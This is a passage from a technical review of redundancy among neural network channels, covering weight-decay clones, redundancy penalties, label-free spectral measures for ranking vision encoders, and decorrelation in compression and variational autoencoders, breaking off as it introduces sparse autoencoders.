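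Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training set. On CIFAR-10, the full network stopped making training errors after about 160 passes through the data. The clones formed over the next 20 passes, and test error fell slightly during that time, though most of its improvement had come earlier. The same architecture did not split into clones without weight decay, so width alone was not enough to produce them.

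Clones also didn't appear on ImageNet, where even a ResNet50 with 8,192 final channels misclassified about 8% of its training images. Its test error was comparable to published results, so a network can generalise well without clones. Doimo and colleagues changed width, weight decay and training time, all of which affect accuracy in other ways, and never added or removed clones while holding the rest fixed. Their results fit the idea that averaging over copies reduces noise, but they don't establish how much of the benefit of width comes from this averaging.

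Nanda and colleagues looked for similar redundancy in 30 pretrained models, training a new probe each time. The share of channels they could discard grew with the width of the layer. A version of ResNet50 with only eight final channels needed nearly all of them. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes, had more redundant channels than ordinary ones.

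They also tried to vary redundancy by training eight networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, in addition to the DeCov model described earlier. They expected both methods to spread similar information over more channels, but the removable share stayed almost the same.

How this spare capacity relates to accuracy depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues list six architectures with their ImageNet accuracy and the share of channels that could be removed while keeping 90% of the probe's accuracy. The rank correlation between the two is 0.79 when the probe's task is CIFAR-10 and −0.34 when it is flower recognition. Six models of different widths are not enough to establish the true relationship.

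Nanda and colleagues found that the accuracy lost by discarding channels was concentrated in a few classes instead of being spread evenly, so a small average loss can hide a large one for some kinds of image.

### Is there a best amount of redundancy?

To test their claim that an intermediate level of redundancy is best, Bi and colleagues trained masked autoencoders to reconstruct images with 75% of the patches hidden. They added a penalty on spectral redundancy, which falls as the effective rank rises. After training, they froze each encoder and fitted a linear probe on CIFAR-100.

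| Penalty weight | Spectral redundancy | Validation loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.0293 | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.0293 | 36.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.0297 | 41.4% |
| 500 | 0.19 | 0.0315 | 39.6% |

The large rise from 35.6% to 41.4% is a good reason to think that the unpenalised encoder's spectrum was too uneven for this probe. The evidence for a peak is much weaker, because the fall after it depends on the last run alone, which scored 1.8 points below the best one. Sampling error on the 10,000 test images is about half a point for each accuracy, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

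Variation between training runs is a more serious concern. Bi and colleagues used the same random seeds throughout, which removes one source of difference between the four settings but doesn't show how much accuracy would change with different seeds. The first two runs have the same redundancy to two decimal places, but their accuracies differ by 0.7 points.

Bi and colleagues fit a quadratic curve to the results to locate the optimum. A quadratic has three free parameters, and the four runs cover only three levels of redundancy, so the curve can pass exactly through the average accuracy at each level. The runs therefore can't be used to test whether a quadratic is the right shape. The curve's peak would be at a redundancy of about 0.47, but no runs between 0.19 and 0.51 were done to confirm this.

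The penalty weights also have a gap, from 0.01 to 500. At a weight of 500, the penalty in the last run would contribute 95 to the loss, while reconstruction contributed about 0.03. Reconstruction became only 7.5% worse, which would be surprising with such a large penalty, so 500 may be a misprint for 0.05. Either way, several intermediate weights with several seeds each would be a much better test.

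It is also unclear what the penalty changed, since spectral redundancy can't distinguish dependence from unequal variance. Whitening each encoder's channels before fitting the probe would help clarify this. If the four accuracies then became similar, the penalty had mainly made the same information easier to fit. If they still differed, the encoders had probably learned different information.

Bi and colleagues go further and write that training naturally settles near the optimum. Their baseline contradicts this. Without a penalty, the encoder settled at 0.96, and it reached 0.51 only when they chose a suitable weight for it. They accept that other training methods, such as learning to tell images apart, may benefit from minimising redundancy.

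### The theorems behind the optimum

Bi and colleagues offer two theorems to explain the peak. The first concerns D(R), the lowest reconstruction error achievable at redundancy R. They assume that D falls at first and rises later, which is the shape they are trying to explain, and conclude that D(R) + λR is smallest somewhere between the extremes. Even with this assumption, the conclusion doesn't hold for every λ. If D(R) = (R − ½)² for R between 0 and 1, and λ = 2, the sum increases over the whole range, so its minimum is at R = 0.

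Theorem 2 is more ambitious, because it tries to derive the shape from two lemmas about the task error E(R). Lemma 3 is the capacity argument. The channels' separate entropies add up to at most C₀, so redundancy leaves at most C₀ − R for useful information, and this puts a floor under the error. Lemma 4 holds that a little redundancy protects against noise, which puts a ceiling on the error. But Theorem 2 reverses both inequalities:

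| | Capacity bound | Robustness bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas 3 and 4 | E(R) ≥ g_info(C₀ − R) | E(R) ≤ g_robust(R) |
| Theorem 2 | E(R) ≤ g_info(C₀ − R) | E(R) ≥ g_robust(R) |

There is another sign error in Lemma 3, which makes g_info an increasing function. The floor would then rise with available capacity, when it should fall.

Correcting the signs would not make the theorem valid, because upper and lower bounds on the error don't determine where its minimum is unless they are tight enough to rule out a minimum at either end. Suppose that, as redundancy grows, the lower bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the upper bound falls from 0.5 to 0.4. An error that rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.35 stays within these bounds and is lowest at zero redundancy. The same error also fits Theorem 2's version, in which the lower bound falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the upper bound rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

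The robustness lemma also concerns noise that damages the representation or the inputs, but the probes were tested without any added noise. Testing even a sound version of the theorem would therefore have needed a different experiment.

It is still plausible that generalisation is best at an intermediate level of redundancy. *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks* (2015) analyses a penalty that makes hidden units more diverse. Greater diversity lowers a bound on estimation error, which comes from having limited data, but raises a bound on approximation error, which comes from restricting what the network can represent. The best level of diversity depends on the balance between the two, so this analysis gives no reason to expect the same level to be best for all networks.

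### Separating a diagnosis from a shortcut

Penalties can be more useful when researchers know which dependence is harmful. Müller and Berens studied shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in its training data. In their chest X-ray task, 95% of the training images showed either a patient of one sex with fluid around the lungs or a patient of the other sex without it, so a network could do well by recognising sex.

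Each encoder had four channels, two for the diagnosis and two for the shortcut, and the training loss penalised dependence between the two pairs. Other tasks used handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the shortcut, and eye scans with an artificial noise pattern. The hardest test reversed the association between label and shortcut, so the common combinations became rare.

The table gives the AUROC on this reversed test. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 50%. Rebalancing means showing the rare combinations more often during training.

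| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Mutual information penalty | 98% | 85% | 97% |

The distance correlation penalty alone barely helped with the X-rays. A classifier could still predict sex from the diagnosis channels with 76% accuracy, compared with 85% without the penalty and 54% when Müller and Berens also rebalanced the data.

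One explanation is that the labels themselves share information. If two balanced labels match in 95% of images, they share about 0.71 bits. Channels that encoded both labels perfectly would have to share at least as much, so the penalty conflicts with accurate classification. Rebalancing removes most of the conflict. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual information penalty worked without rebalancing, although training took much longer.

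With both distance correlation and rebalancing, the two diagnosis channels often collapsed onto a line. The channels are perfectly correlated unless that line is parallel to an axis. The most consistent method in the benchmark therefore reduced dependence between the pairs while allowing almost complete redundancy within one pair. An average over all channels would mix these two effects.

The benefit depended on how severe the problem was. For the digits, no method substantially improved performance on the reversed test until the association in the training data exceeded 85%. On the original eye-scan test, which had no artificial noise, nearly every method, including the unmitigated one, scored about 99%. Müller and Berens also needed labels for the shortcut, so their results support removing a particular dependence that someone has already identified.

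### Why a helpful penalty may not give a useful score

Suppose that reducing redundancy really did improve every network. Low redundancy could still be a sign of a worse network when comparing different ones. Here is an invented example with three architectures:

| Network | Redundancy without penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Redundancy with penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
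| Narrow | 0.2 | 70% | 0.1 | 72% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 80% | 0.3 | 82% |
| Wide | 0.6 | 90% | 0.5 | 92% |

The penalty adds two points of accuracy each time, yet across all six networks the correlation between redundancy and accuracy is +0.91. Choosing the least redundant network would give 72% accuracy, while the best network reaches 92%. Width raises both redundancy and accuracy here, much as it did in the networks that Doimo and colleagues studied, and it has a larger effect than the penalty.

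Researchers also choose the strength of a penalty by trying several values and keeping the best. Cogswell and colleagues tuned the DeCov weight separately for each dataset, and Zbontar and colleagues tuned λ. A gain at the chosen strength means some pressure against redundancy was useful. Using redundancy to rank networks requires a stronger relationship, in which less redundancy goes with higher accuracy over the whole range being compared.

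Penalising a quantity can even weaken its connection with accuracy. Among networks trained without DeCov, small covariances might be a sign of plentiful data or effective dropout. With the penalty, training can also reduce covariances by rotating the channels or shrinking their activity, which doesn't necessarily improve predictions.

Conversely, a score might rank networks well even though penalising it would not improve them. If the coupling index is low in accurate networks only because successful training has moved their weights away from a uniform starting distribution, we could use it to identify networks that failed to train. But forcing a failed network's weights into a normal distribution would lower its index without making the network more accurate.

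## Do label-free measures rank trained models by downstream accuracy?

Someone who needs an image encoder can choose from hundreds of public ones, but testing each with a probe takes labels and time. A label-free measure would help if it put the encoders in roughly the right order of accuracy, whatever the reason for the differences. Spectral measures often manage this for models trained with the same recipe. Across recipes they are much less reliable, and they partly reflect how many channels each model has. (Worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this report unless a source is named.)

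### The original claims

Garrido and colleagues first tested RankMe among encoders trained with the same method. They trained 110 encoders of one architecture with five self-supervised methods, varying settings such as the learning rate and the weights in the loss. They computed RankMe on the projector's outputs and compared it with the accuracy of probes on 11 datasets. Within each method, accuracy generally rose with RankMe, but there were exceptions. For example, among VICReg encoders tested on car models, the most accurate did not have the highest rank. They therefore call a high rank necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy, and for the same reason they limit RankMe to comparing runs of one method.

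Part of their argument is a theorem that a representation with too few directions can't fit a target that needs more, because a linear probe's outputs can't vary in more directions than its inputs do. But the theorem concerns exact rank, which counts every direction with any variance. Two independent channels with variances of 1 and 0.0001 have an exact rank of 2 but a RankMe of only 1.06, and a probe without a penalty can use both channels. The evidence that a high RankMe is necessary is therefore empirical.

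Garrido and colleagues choose a setting without labels by taking the value with the highest RankMe. They ran nine such searches and measured ImageNet accuracy with probes on the projector's outputs. On average, RankMe's choices were 0.3 percentage points less accurate than choices made with labels, and α-ReQ's were 5.7 points less accurate. The α-ReQ gap came mostly from a few poor choices, such as a VICReg learning rate that gave 36.2% instead of 59.7%.

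α-ReQ and NE-Sum both date from 2022. As Arputharaj and colleagues recount, the researchers who proposed α-ReQ argued that representations are best when α is close to 1. Those who proposed NE-Sum found that higher values, which mean more even variance, went with better downstream performance. These recommendations conflict. With 1,000 channels, a spectrum with α = 1 has an NE-Sum of about 7.5, when the maximum is 1,000.

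*LiDAR* (2023) addresses a different weakness, which is that RankMe counts every direction with variance, including those unrelated to an image's content. LiDAR adapts linear discriminant analysis, a classification method that compares variation between classes with variation within them. It treats each image as its own class and the image's distorted views as the members of that class, so it needs no labels. It then takes the effective rank of the variation between images, measured relative to the variation among views of the same image. In the paper's experiments, RankMe correlated poorly with downstream performance for most models, while LiDAR correlated highly for all of them.

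Remixing the channels with an invertible matrix changes both kinds of variation together, so LiDAR's score stays essentially the same. Remixing doesn't affect the accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe either, which may help LiDAR predict that accuracy. But LiDAR doesn't measure redundancy, because remixing can make independent channels almost identical while barely changing the score.

### A comparison of 260 vision models

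In August 2026, Arputharaj and colleagues published a much broader test, which scored 260 vision models with different architectures, training methods and training data, and compared the scores with accuracy on six main datasets. They measured accuracy with two probes. One was a linear probe fitted by least squares with a small ridge penalty, and the other gave each test image the label of its nearest training image. Because many of the models are closely related, the researchers grouped them by architecture, width and training objective, and resampled whole groups to judge statistical significance.

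The table gives Spearman correlations with the linear probe's accuracy. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| RankMe / number of channels | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.55 |
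| NE-Sum | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Condition number | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |

RankMe correlates positively with downstream accuracy on every dataset, and significantly on all but Flowers-102, but the correlations are too weak to be much use. If the rankings by score and accuracy are related roughly as they would be for two jointly Gaussian variables, the higher-scoring of two random models is also the more accurate 53% of the time at a correlation of 0.09, and 66% of the time at 0.46. Dividing RankMe by the number of channels removes most of the association, and reverses it on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

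RankMe and NE-Sum mostly did better with the nearest-neighbour probe, where RankMe's correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. Unlike a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour probe can't reweight low-variance directions, so its accuracy depends more on the spectrum.

α-ReQ did poorly. If α = 1 were ideal, accuracy should rise with α among models whose α is below 1. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, it fell instead, with correlations of −0.54, −0.35 and −0.32. The choice of eigenvalues for the fit could even reverse the result. On Flowers-102, the correlation between α and accuracy was 0.32 with Arputharaj and colleagues' usual range and −0.29 when they stopped halfway through the spectrum. Both values were statistically significant.

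The condition number seemed to predict linear-probe accuracy on four datasets, but with a nearest-neighbour probe its correlations were close to zero on three of them. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that its success came from the least-squares solver, whose numerical stability depends on the condition number. The change of probe shows that the success was largely specific to the linear fit. But instability should make a high condition number go with lower accuracy, and the correlations were positive. Width might explain this, because models with more channels tend to have a lower minimum singular value, which raises the condition number, and they also give a linear probe more features to combine. On EuroSAT the correlation was still 0.33 with the nearest-neighbour probe, so the solver can't fully explain the result there.

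### Intrinsic dimension

The best predictor overall was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within the cloud of representations. The cloud may be curved. For example, points along a spiral have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number says how far along the spiral a point is. Arputharaj and colleagues used an estimator called TwoNN:

1. For each point, divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest neighbour.
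2. Take the logarithm of each ratio and average over all points.
3. The estimate is 1 divided by this average.

In a space with many dimensions, volume grows rapidly with distance, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly further away than its nearest. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty. Estimates of the dimension tend to be somewhat too low when the true dimension is above 20.

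Intrinsic dimension doesn't measure redundancy among channels. If we duplicate each of a representation's ten independent channels, half the channels become redundant. But every distance grows by a factor of √2, so the ratios between distances and the estimated dimension stay the same. Intrinsic dimension can also be low when correlations are zero. The sine and cosine of an evenly distributed angle are uncorrelated and have an effective rank of 2, but their intrinsic dimension is 1.

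An intrinsic dimension far below the number of channels implies that the channels depend on each other, because a few coordinates determine all of them. The correlations in the table are negative, so the more accurate models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. This counts against the view that less dependence is always better. Features that suit classification may place images of the same class close together and drop many of the differences between them.

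Model size doesn't fully explain the result. After Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation was −0.43 on CIFAR-100, −0.67 on ImageNet and −0.66 on Flowers-102, but only −0.02 on Places-365, a scene dataset.

### Within architectures and training objectives

RankMe seems to track accuracy far better among models with the same type of architecture. Arputharaj and colleagues divided 234 of the models into four types (ConvNeXt, RegNet, ResNet and vision transformers) and correlated RankMe with accuracy for each type on each of six datasets. Of the 24 correlations, 23 were significantly positive, and the highest was 0.94. When they divided RankMe by the number of channels, only one correlation was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative.

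Larger models within a type tend to have more channels and higher accuracy, so RankMe may largely be a stand-in for model size, which is already known. Dividing RankMe by width does not fully correct for this, because the ratio can also change with width. For example, if the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, going from 500 to 2,000 channels raises RankMe from about 400 to about 1,550 but lowers RankMe per channel from 0.80 to 0.78. If wider models are more accurate, the corrected score can therefore correlate negatively with accuracy even though every spectrum has the same shape. Comparing models of equal width would show more clearly what RankMe adds.

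Intrinsic dimension became less reliable in the same breakdown. For ResNets, it had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the six datasets. On CIFAR-100, its correlation was −0.06, while RankMe's was 0.84.

The training objective matters as well. Arputharaj and colleagues also tested Self-Cluster, which scales every representation to length 1 and measures how far the results are from an even spread over a sphere. They class it as a measure of relations between points, but in large samples it equals

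(1/PR − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

where PR is the participation ratio of the scaled representations, computed without subtracting channel means. It is therefore another measure of how uneven the spectrum is, and a large mean shared by all inputs can push it close to 1. The table counts the datasets, out of six, on which each measure had a significant correlation with linear-probe accuracy.

| Measure | 32 self-supervised models | 209 supervised models |
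|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 2 positive | 5 positive |
| RankMe / number of channels | 3 positive | 2 negative |
| NE-Sum | 6 positive | 2 positive, 1 negative |
| Self-Cluster | 5 negative | None |
| Intrinsic dimension | 5 negative | 3 negative |

Among self-supervised models, a more even spectrum usually went with higher accuracy. These methods have to prevent collapse, and some models may prevent it better than others. Supervised training doesn't need an even spectrum, because labels already force the classes apart. But the self-supervised group is small, and its training data ranged from ImageNet alone to more than a billion web images. The amount of data could have affected both accuracy and the spectrum.

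### One recipe at a time: speech and pathology

Speech models provide a cleaner test. In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with one recipe, changing only the batch size and the share of audio hidden from the model. They applied RankMe's formula after 50,000 of the 200,000 training steps, using about an hour of audio. The correlation between this early rank and the finished models' word error rate was −0.90, so models with a higher rank tended to make fewer errors. The correlation for the training loss was −0.30, so a higher loss was weakly associated with fewer errors. Hiding more audio raises the loss by making the training task harder, but it can also make the model learn more about speech.

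These figures are for English speech from the same collection as the training data. The correlation between early rank and final error was 0.16 for Basque speech and 0.32, in the wrong direction, for checking a speaker's identity. In both cases there was little difference between the finished models to predict. Their error rates on Basque differed by at most 2.8 points, and 90% of them were within a point of each other on speaker identity.

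Labels still gave a better forecast where they were available. A brief test on transcribed speech at 50,000 steps had a correlation of about 0.95 with the final error rate. Whetten and colleagues also found that the layers whose scores best predicted performance weren't the most useful layers for the task, so someone without labels would have to guess which layer to score.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) used RankMe on models that analyse microscope images of tissue. The models had the same architecture and training method, and differed only in the magnifications of their training images. Those trained on four fixed magnifications had a lower RankMe at the magnifications in between, and on one benchmark their accuracy in classifying cancers also clearly dipped there. Sampling magnifications continuously removed the dips in RankMe and raised accuracy at some intermediate magnifications by about four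 points. But the sampling method with the highest worst-case RankMe did not improve accuracy at the highest and lowest magnifications. The paper suggests that its cancer tasks may not need the fine detail visible at high magnification, and describes the link between representation quality and performance as task-dependent.

### Warning signs for new classes

Transfer to new classes is a harder test, because models with almost the same accuracy on familiar data can differ widely. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 to test accuracies between 88% and 95%, then examined which measurements on CIFAR-10 predicted the accuracy of linear probes fitted on CIFAR-100. The average size of the off-diagonal covariances, a label-free measure of redundancy, predicted probe accuracy weakly and inconsistently,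 as did the other simple statistics they tried.

The better predictors described the distribution of each class's representations. They included the participation ratio within classes, an "effective dimension", and a "utility" that falls when a network compresses a class without making it easier to separate from the others. All of these require class labels for the original data but not for the new task.

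Chou and colleagues then applied effective dimension and utility to public ImageNet models. PyTorch, a software library, offers an older and a newer set of weights for many architectures, and the newer set has higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, the two measures gave a clear prediction of which set would transfer better to nine other datasets. These predictions were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Across all 20 architectures tested, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was correct only 37% of the time.

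Always choosing the older weights would have done nearly as well, getting 85 of the 126 comparisons right (67%). The measures ranked the older weights higher for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their whole advantage of seven comparisons comes from the one exception. The 73% is therefore better evidence against choosing by ImageNet accuracy than for these particular measures. The pattern also didn't extend to corrupted versions of familiar images, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

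Chou and colleagues found that a higher dimension went with better transfer, whereas in the 260-model comparison a lower one did. The two results may be compatible because the studies measured dimension on different data. Chou and colleagues measured it for each class in the original training data, where a low dimension can mean that the network has discarded details needed for new classes. Arputharaj and colleagues measured it across all the images in the dataset being classified, where a low dimension can mean that the features already organise those images well.

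### Language models

Researchers have also applied spectral analysis to language models. *Layer by Layer* (2025) examines their hidden layers, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks their representations across training stages, and *Spectral Lens* (2026) uses the spectra of activations and gradients to diagnose optimisation. Ranking finished models from different developers is a separate problem. The 260-model comparison covered only image classification, so it doesn't address this problem for language models.

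Researchers applying RankMe to text must also decide whether to score tokens or whole texts, because a language model produces a vector for every token. This choice mostly doesn't arise with image encoders, but it does with speech models. Whetten and colleagues got their correlation of −0.90 by treating every time step as a separate input. When they first summed the vectors within each recording, the correlation weakened to −0.77.

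### Why the recipe matters

Runs of one recipe share an architecture, a width and a training objective. If one run has a much lower effective rank than the others, something probably went wrong in training that is also likely to reduce accuracy. Between recipes, effective rank also differs because one model has more channels or an objective that rewards an even spectrum. Those differences can raise the rank without making the representation more useful.

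The direction of the relationship between a label-free measure and prediction error can depend on what else is controlled for. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to predict the next step of simulated physical systems, and also tested them on systems that were not in the training data. They added up the information that each neuron separately carried about the future of the learned representation. This total is high when many neurons carry the same information, so it partly reflects redundancy. A higher total went with lower prediction error, but with higher error once they controlled for how well the representation predicted its own future.

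## Does lower redundancy go with better reconstruction?

Overlapping channels don't by themselves stop a network from rebuilding its input. A decoder that can undo any invertible mixing of the channels works equally well with coupled and uncoupled ones. Coupling matters when something is scarce: the number of channels, the precision of their values, or the bits available to store them. Yavuz and Yanikoglu found that autoencoders with a high coupling index reconstructed badly, but they didn't test whether any of these shortages was the cause. (Worked numbers in this section are calculations made for this report unless a source is named.)

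### What a decoder can undo

The earlier argument about remixing the inputs to a linear probe also applies to decoders. If z becomes z′ = Az, where A is invertible, replacing the decoder g with g′(z′) = g(A⁻¹z′) gives the same output. A decoder that starts with a fully connected layer can absorb A⁻¹ into that layer's weights, so it needs no extra parameters. Unlike a linear probe, a sufficiently flexible decoder can also undo nonlinear mixing.

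Linear autoencoders are the simplest case. The best one with d channels keeps the d directions in which the data vary most. Any d channels that span those directions allow the same reconstruction error, whether their correlations are 0 or 0.99.

When channels have limited precision, redundancy can make reconstruction worse. For example, if we store two independent numbers with variance 1 in separate channels and add noise with variance 0.01 to each channel, the best decoder has a total squared error of about 0.02. If we instead mix the numbers so that the channels still have variance 1 but a correlation of 0.99, one of the numbers lies along a direction with a variance of only 0.01. This is no larger than the noise variance, so the total error rises to about 0.5. Without the noise, both arrangements would allow perfect reconstruction.

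### How many bits does decorrelation save?

Transform coding, which JPEG uses, converts data into less correlated channels before rounding and storing them. Encoding a Gaussian channel of variance v with a mean squared error of D requires at least ½ log₂(v/D) bits.

Consider again the two Gaussian channels with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. For an error of 0.01, coding them separately takes 3.32 bits each. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives uncorrelated channels with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, which take 3.66 and 2.66 bits, or 3.16 on average. Rotation preserves distances, so the error in the original channels is still 0.01. The saving per channel is

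−¼ log₂(1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.16 bits

For two unit-variance Gaussian channels with a correlation of 0.6, decorrelating them before coding saves 0.32 bits (0.223 nats) across the pair, which equals their total correlation. The saving is the same for any mean squared error per channel up to 0.4. If the number of bits is fixed instead, decorrelation lowers the error by 20%.

The saving depends on giving more bits to the channel with more variance. If we whiten the channels and give both the same number of bits, the error is 1.6 times as large as before along one axis and 0.4 times as large along the other. The average error is unchanged, so the saving disappears.

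A coder can also save the bits without decorrelating the channels. It can store the first channel, use it to predict the second, and store only the prediction error, which has a variance of 0.64. At high precision this saves 0.32 bits on the second channel, the same total saving as before.

Learned image compression uses both strategies. *MambaVC* (2024) describes an encoder that removes some redundancy and a second network that predicts the mean and spread of each latent value, so that predictable values take fewer bits. *Causal Contextual Prediction for Learned Image Compression* (2020) points out that the encoder leaves dependence between channels, and *MLIC* (2022) saves bits by modelling the remaining dependence across channels and image positions.

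Correlated latent channels waste bits only if the prediction step misses the correlation. *What and Where to Adapt* (2026), which adapts codecs for machine vision, treats high similarity between channels as wasted bitrate, but it measures that similarity before prediction, so it can't establish that bits are wasted. The paper also measures the correlation between neighbouring positions after subtracting the predicted mean and dividing by the predicted spread, which is more informative because it shows the correlation that remains after prediction. This correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.25 when the prediction network was adapted along with the encoder.

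Pakdaman and Gabbouj (2024), in *Channel-wise Feature Decorrelation for Enhanced Learned Image Compression*, added a decorrelation penalty to two existing codecs. The penalty reduced the bitrate needed for a given quality by 8.06% at best, without making the codecs more complex. The theory predicts a reduction when bits are limited.

### Penalising correlation in ordinary autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder has no bit budget, so the case for decorrelation is weaker. Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Redundancy in the Bottleneck Representation of the Autoencoders*, nevertheless report consistent gains from minimising

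reconstruction error + α Σ cov(z_i, z_j), summed over all i ≠ j

The table gives the root mean squared error on test data, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs. The penalised column shows the best result from the four or five values of α tried.

| Task and number of channels | No penalty | Best penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flower measurements, 2 | 0.0873 ± 0.0438 | 0.0584 ± 0.0028 | 33% |
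| Breast tumour measurements, 6 | 0.0717 ± 0.0056 | 0.0683 ± 0.0055 | 5% |
| Small digit images, 6 | 0.1876 ± 0.0049 | 0.1826 ± 0.0028 | 3% |
| MNIST, 64 | 0.0596 ± 0.0021 | 0.0584 ± 0.0010 | 2% |
| MNIST, 256 | 0.0518 ± 0.0005 | 0.0506 ± 0.0007 | 2% |

Choosing the penalty strength α by test error favours the penalty, and several gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The large gain on the iris data probably reflects one or two failed runs without the penalty, since the standard deviation across the runs without it is half the mean. MNIST with 256 channels is the most convincing case, because all four penalty strengths lowered the error by at least one standard deviation. But the gain was about the same with 64 channels, when it should have been larger if the penalty worked by freeing capacity.

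A bigger problem is that the formula adds up covariances without squaring them, so negative values lower the loss. For two channels with variance 1, the penalty is lowest at a correlation of −1, when each channel completely determines the other. With 256 such channels, 128 pairs of exact opposites would reach the lowest possible penalty, even though half the channels would be redundant. Laakom and colleagues don't report the correlations after training, so their results can't show whether less redundancy caused the lower error.

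Oriou, Krah and Koellermeier (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss*. Their autoencoder switches off channels one at a time for as long as the rest can reconstruct the data. It also penalises the squared difference between the channels' correlation matrix and the identity matrix, so both positive and negative correlations increase the penalty.

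They tested it on 20,000 curves made by adding four polynomials in random amounts. The four amounts, or coefficients, were independent. Starting with eight channels, the network kept four:

| Channels | Mean squared error on test curves |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0000096 |
| 4 | 0.0000097 |
| 3 | 0.0013 |

Adding a fifth channel barely changed the reconstruction error, but going from four to three raised it more than a hundredfold. Redundancy does much harm only when it leaves too few distinct channels for the data.

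The four channels were uncorrelated, but they contained mixtures of the four coefficients. One channel had almost no correlation with any coefficient, even though the network needed it. Low correlation between channels and excellent reconstruction were therefore not enough to recover the quantities that generated the data. A rotation can mix quantities without making them correlated, and the decoder can undo the rotation.

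Oriou and colleagues also applied the method to simulated water flow, where the usual polynomial coefficients depend on one another. In the simpler of two simulations, two latent channels described the change in velocity with depth more accurately than three polynomial coefficients did. Here, exploiting the redundancy among the coefficients did help the network describe the profiles with fewer numbers.

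### The trade-off in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to its channels. For each input, the encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for every channel, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that normal distribution. Training minimises

reconstruction loss + average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of channel values for input x, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution with independent channels. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z).

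β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1. The consequences are clearer if we split that term into three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

I(x; z) is the information that the channels carry about the input. TC(z) is their total correlation, and the last term measures how far each channel's own distribution is from a standard normal. None of the terms can be negative, so a small KL term guarantees a small total correlation. But β-VAE also penalises I(x; z), which the decoder needs to reconstruct the input. In the extreme case, the channels are independent but carry no information about the input.

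The cost is easy to calculate for a single Gaussian source with variance 1, a linear encoder and a linear decoder. Suppose the decoder's assumed noise variance, which sets the weight of the squared error, is 0.1. The information needed for an error of D is ½ ln(1/D), so β-VAE minimises

D / (2 × 0.1) + β × ½ ln(1/D)

At the minimum, the error D is 0.1β, up to a maximum of 1. An ordinary VAE (β = 1) therefore has an error of 0.1. With β = 4 the error is 0.4, and with β = 10 or more the channel carries no information. The same happens to each of several independent sources, even though there is no redundancy to remove.

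FactorVAE and β-TCVAE avoid most of this increase in reconstruction error by strengthening only the penalty on total correlation (TC). FactorVAE adds γ × TC(z) to the ordinary VAE loss, while β-TCVAE multiplies the TC part by β and leaves the other two parts unchanged. The two objectives are identical when β = 1 + γ. In the example with independent sources, the error stays at 0.1 however strong the penalty is.

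The methods differ in how they estimate total correlation. FactorVAE trains a classifier to tell real representations from ones in which each channel's values have been shuffled separately. If the classifier can't do better than chance, the channels look independent. β-TCVAE estimates the relevant probabilities from the other inputs in the batch.

Penalising total correlation can still change what the channels represent. If two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.6, the encoder can store their sum and difference, which are independent and keep all the information. But then neither channel corresponds to a single factor.

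The penalty applies to the sampled values, which include noise, while later users often take only the means. Suppose two channels have identical means, and half of each channel's variance is independent noise. The sampled values then have a correlation of 0.5 and a total correlation of 0.14 nats, but the means are exact copies. A VAE with low total correlation during training can therefore have highly redundant means.

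### Sparse autoencoders and overlapping latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can recognise, raise similar issues. An SAE rebuilds the list of numbers from one layer of the model using a much larger set of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Each latent has an encoder, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

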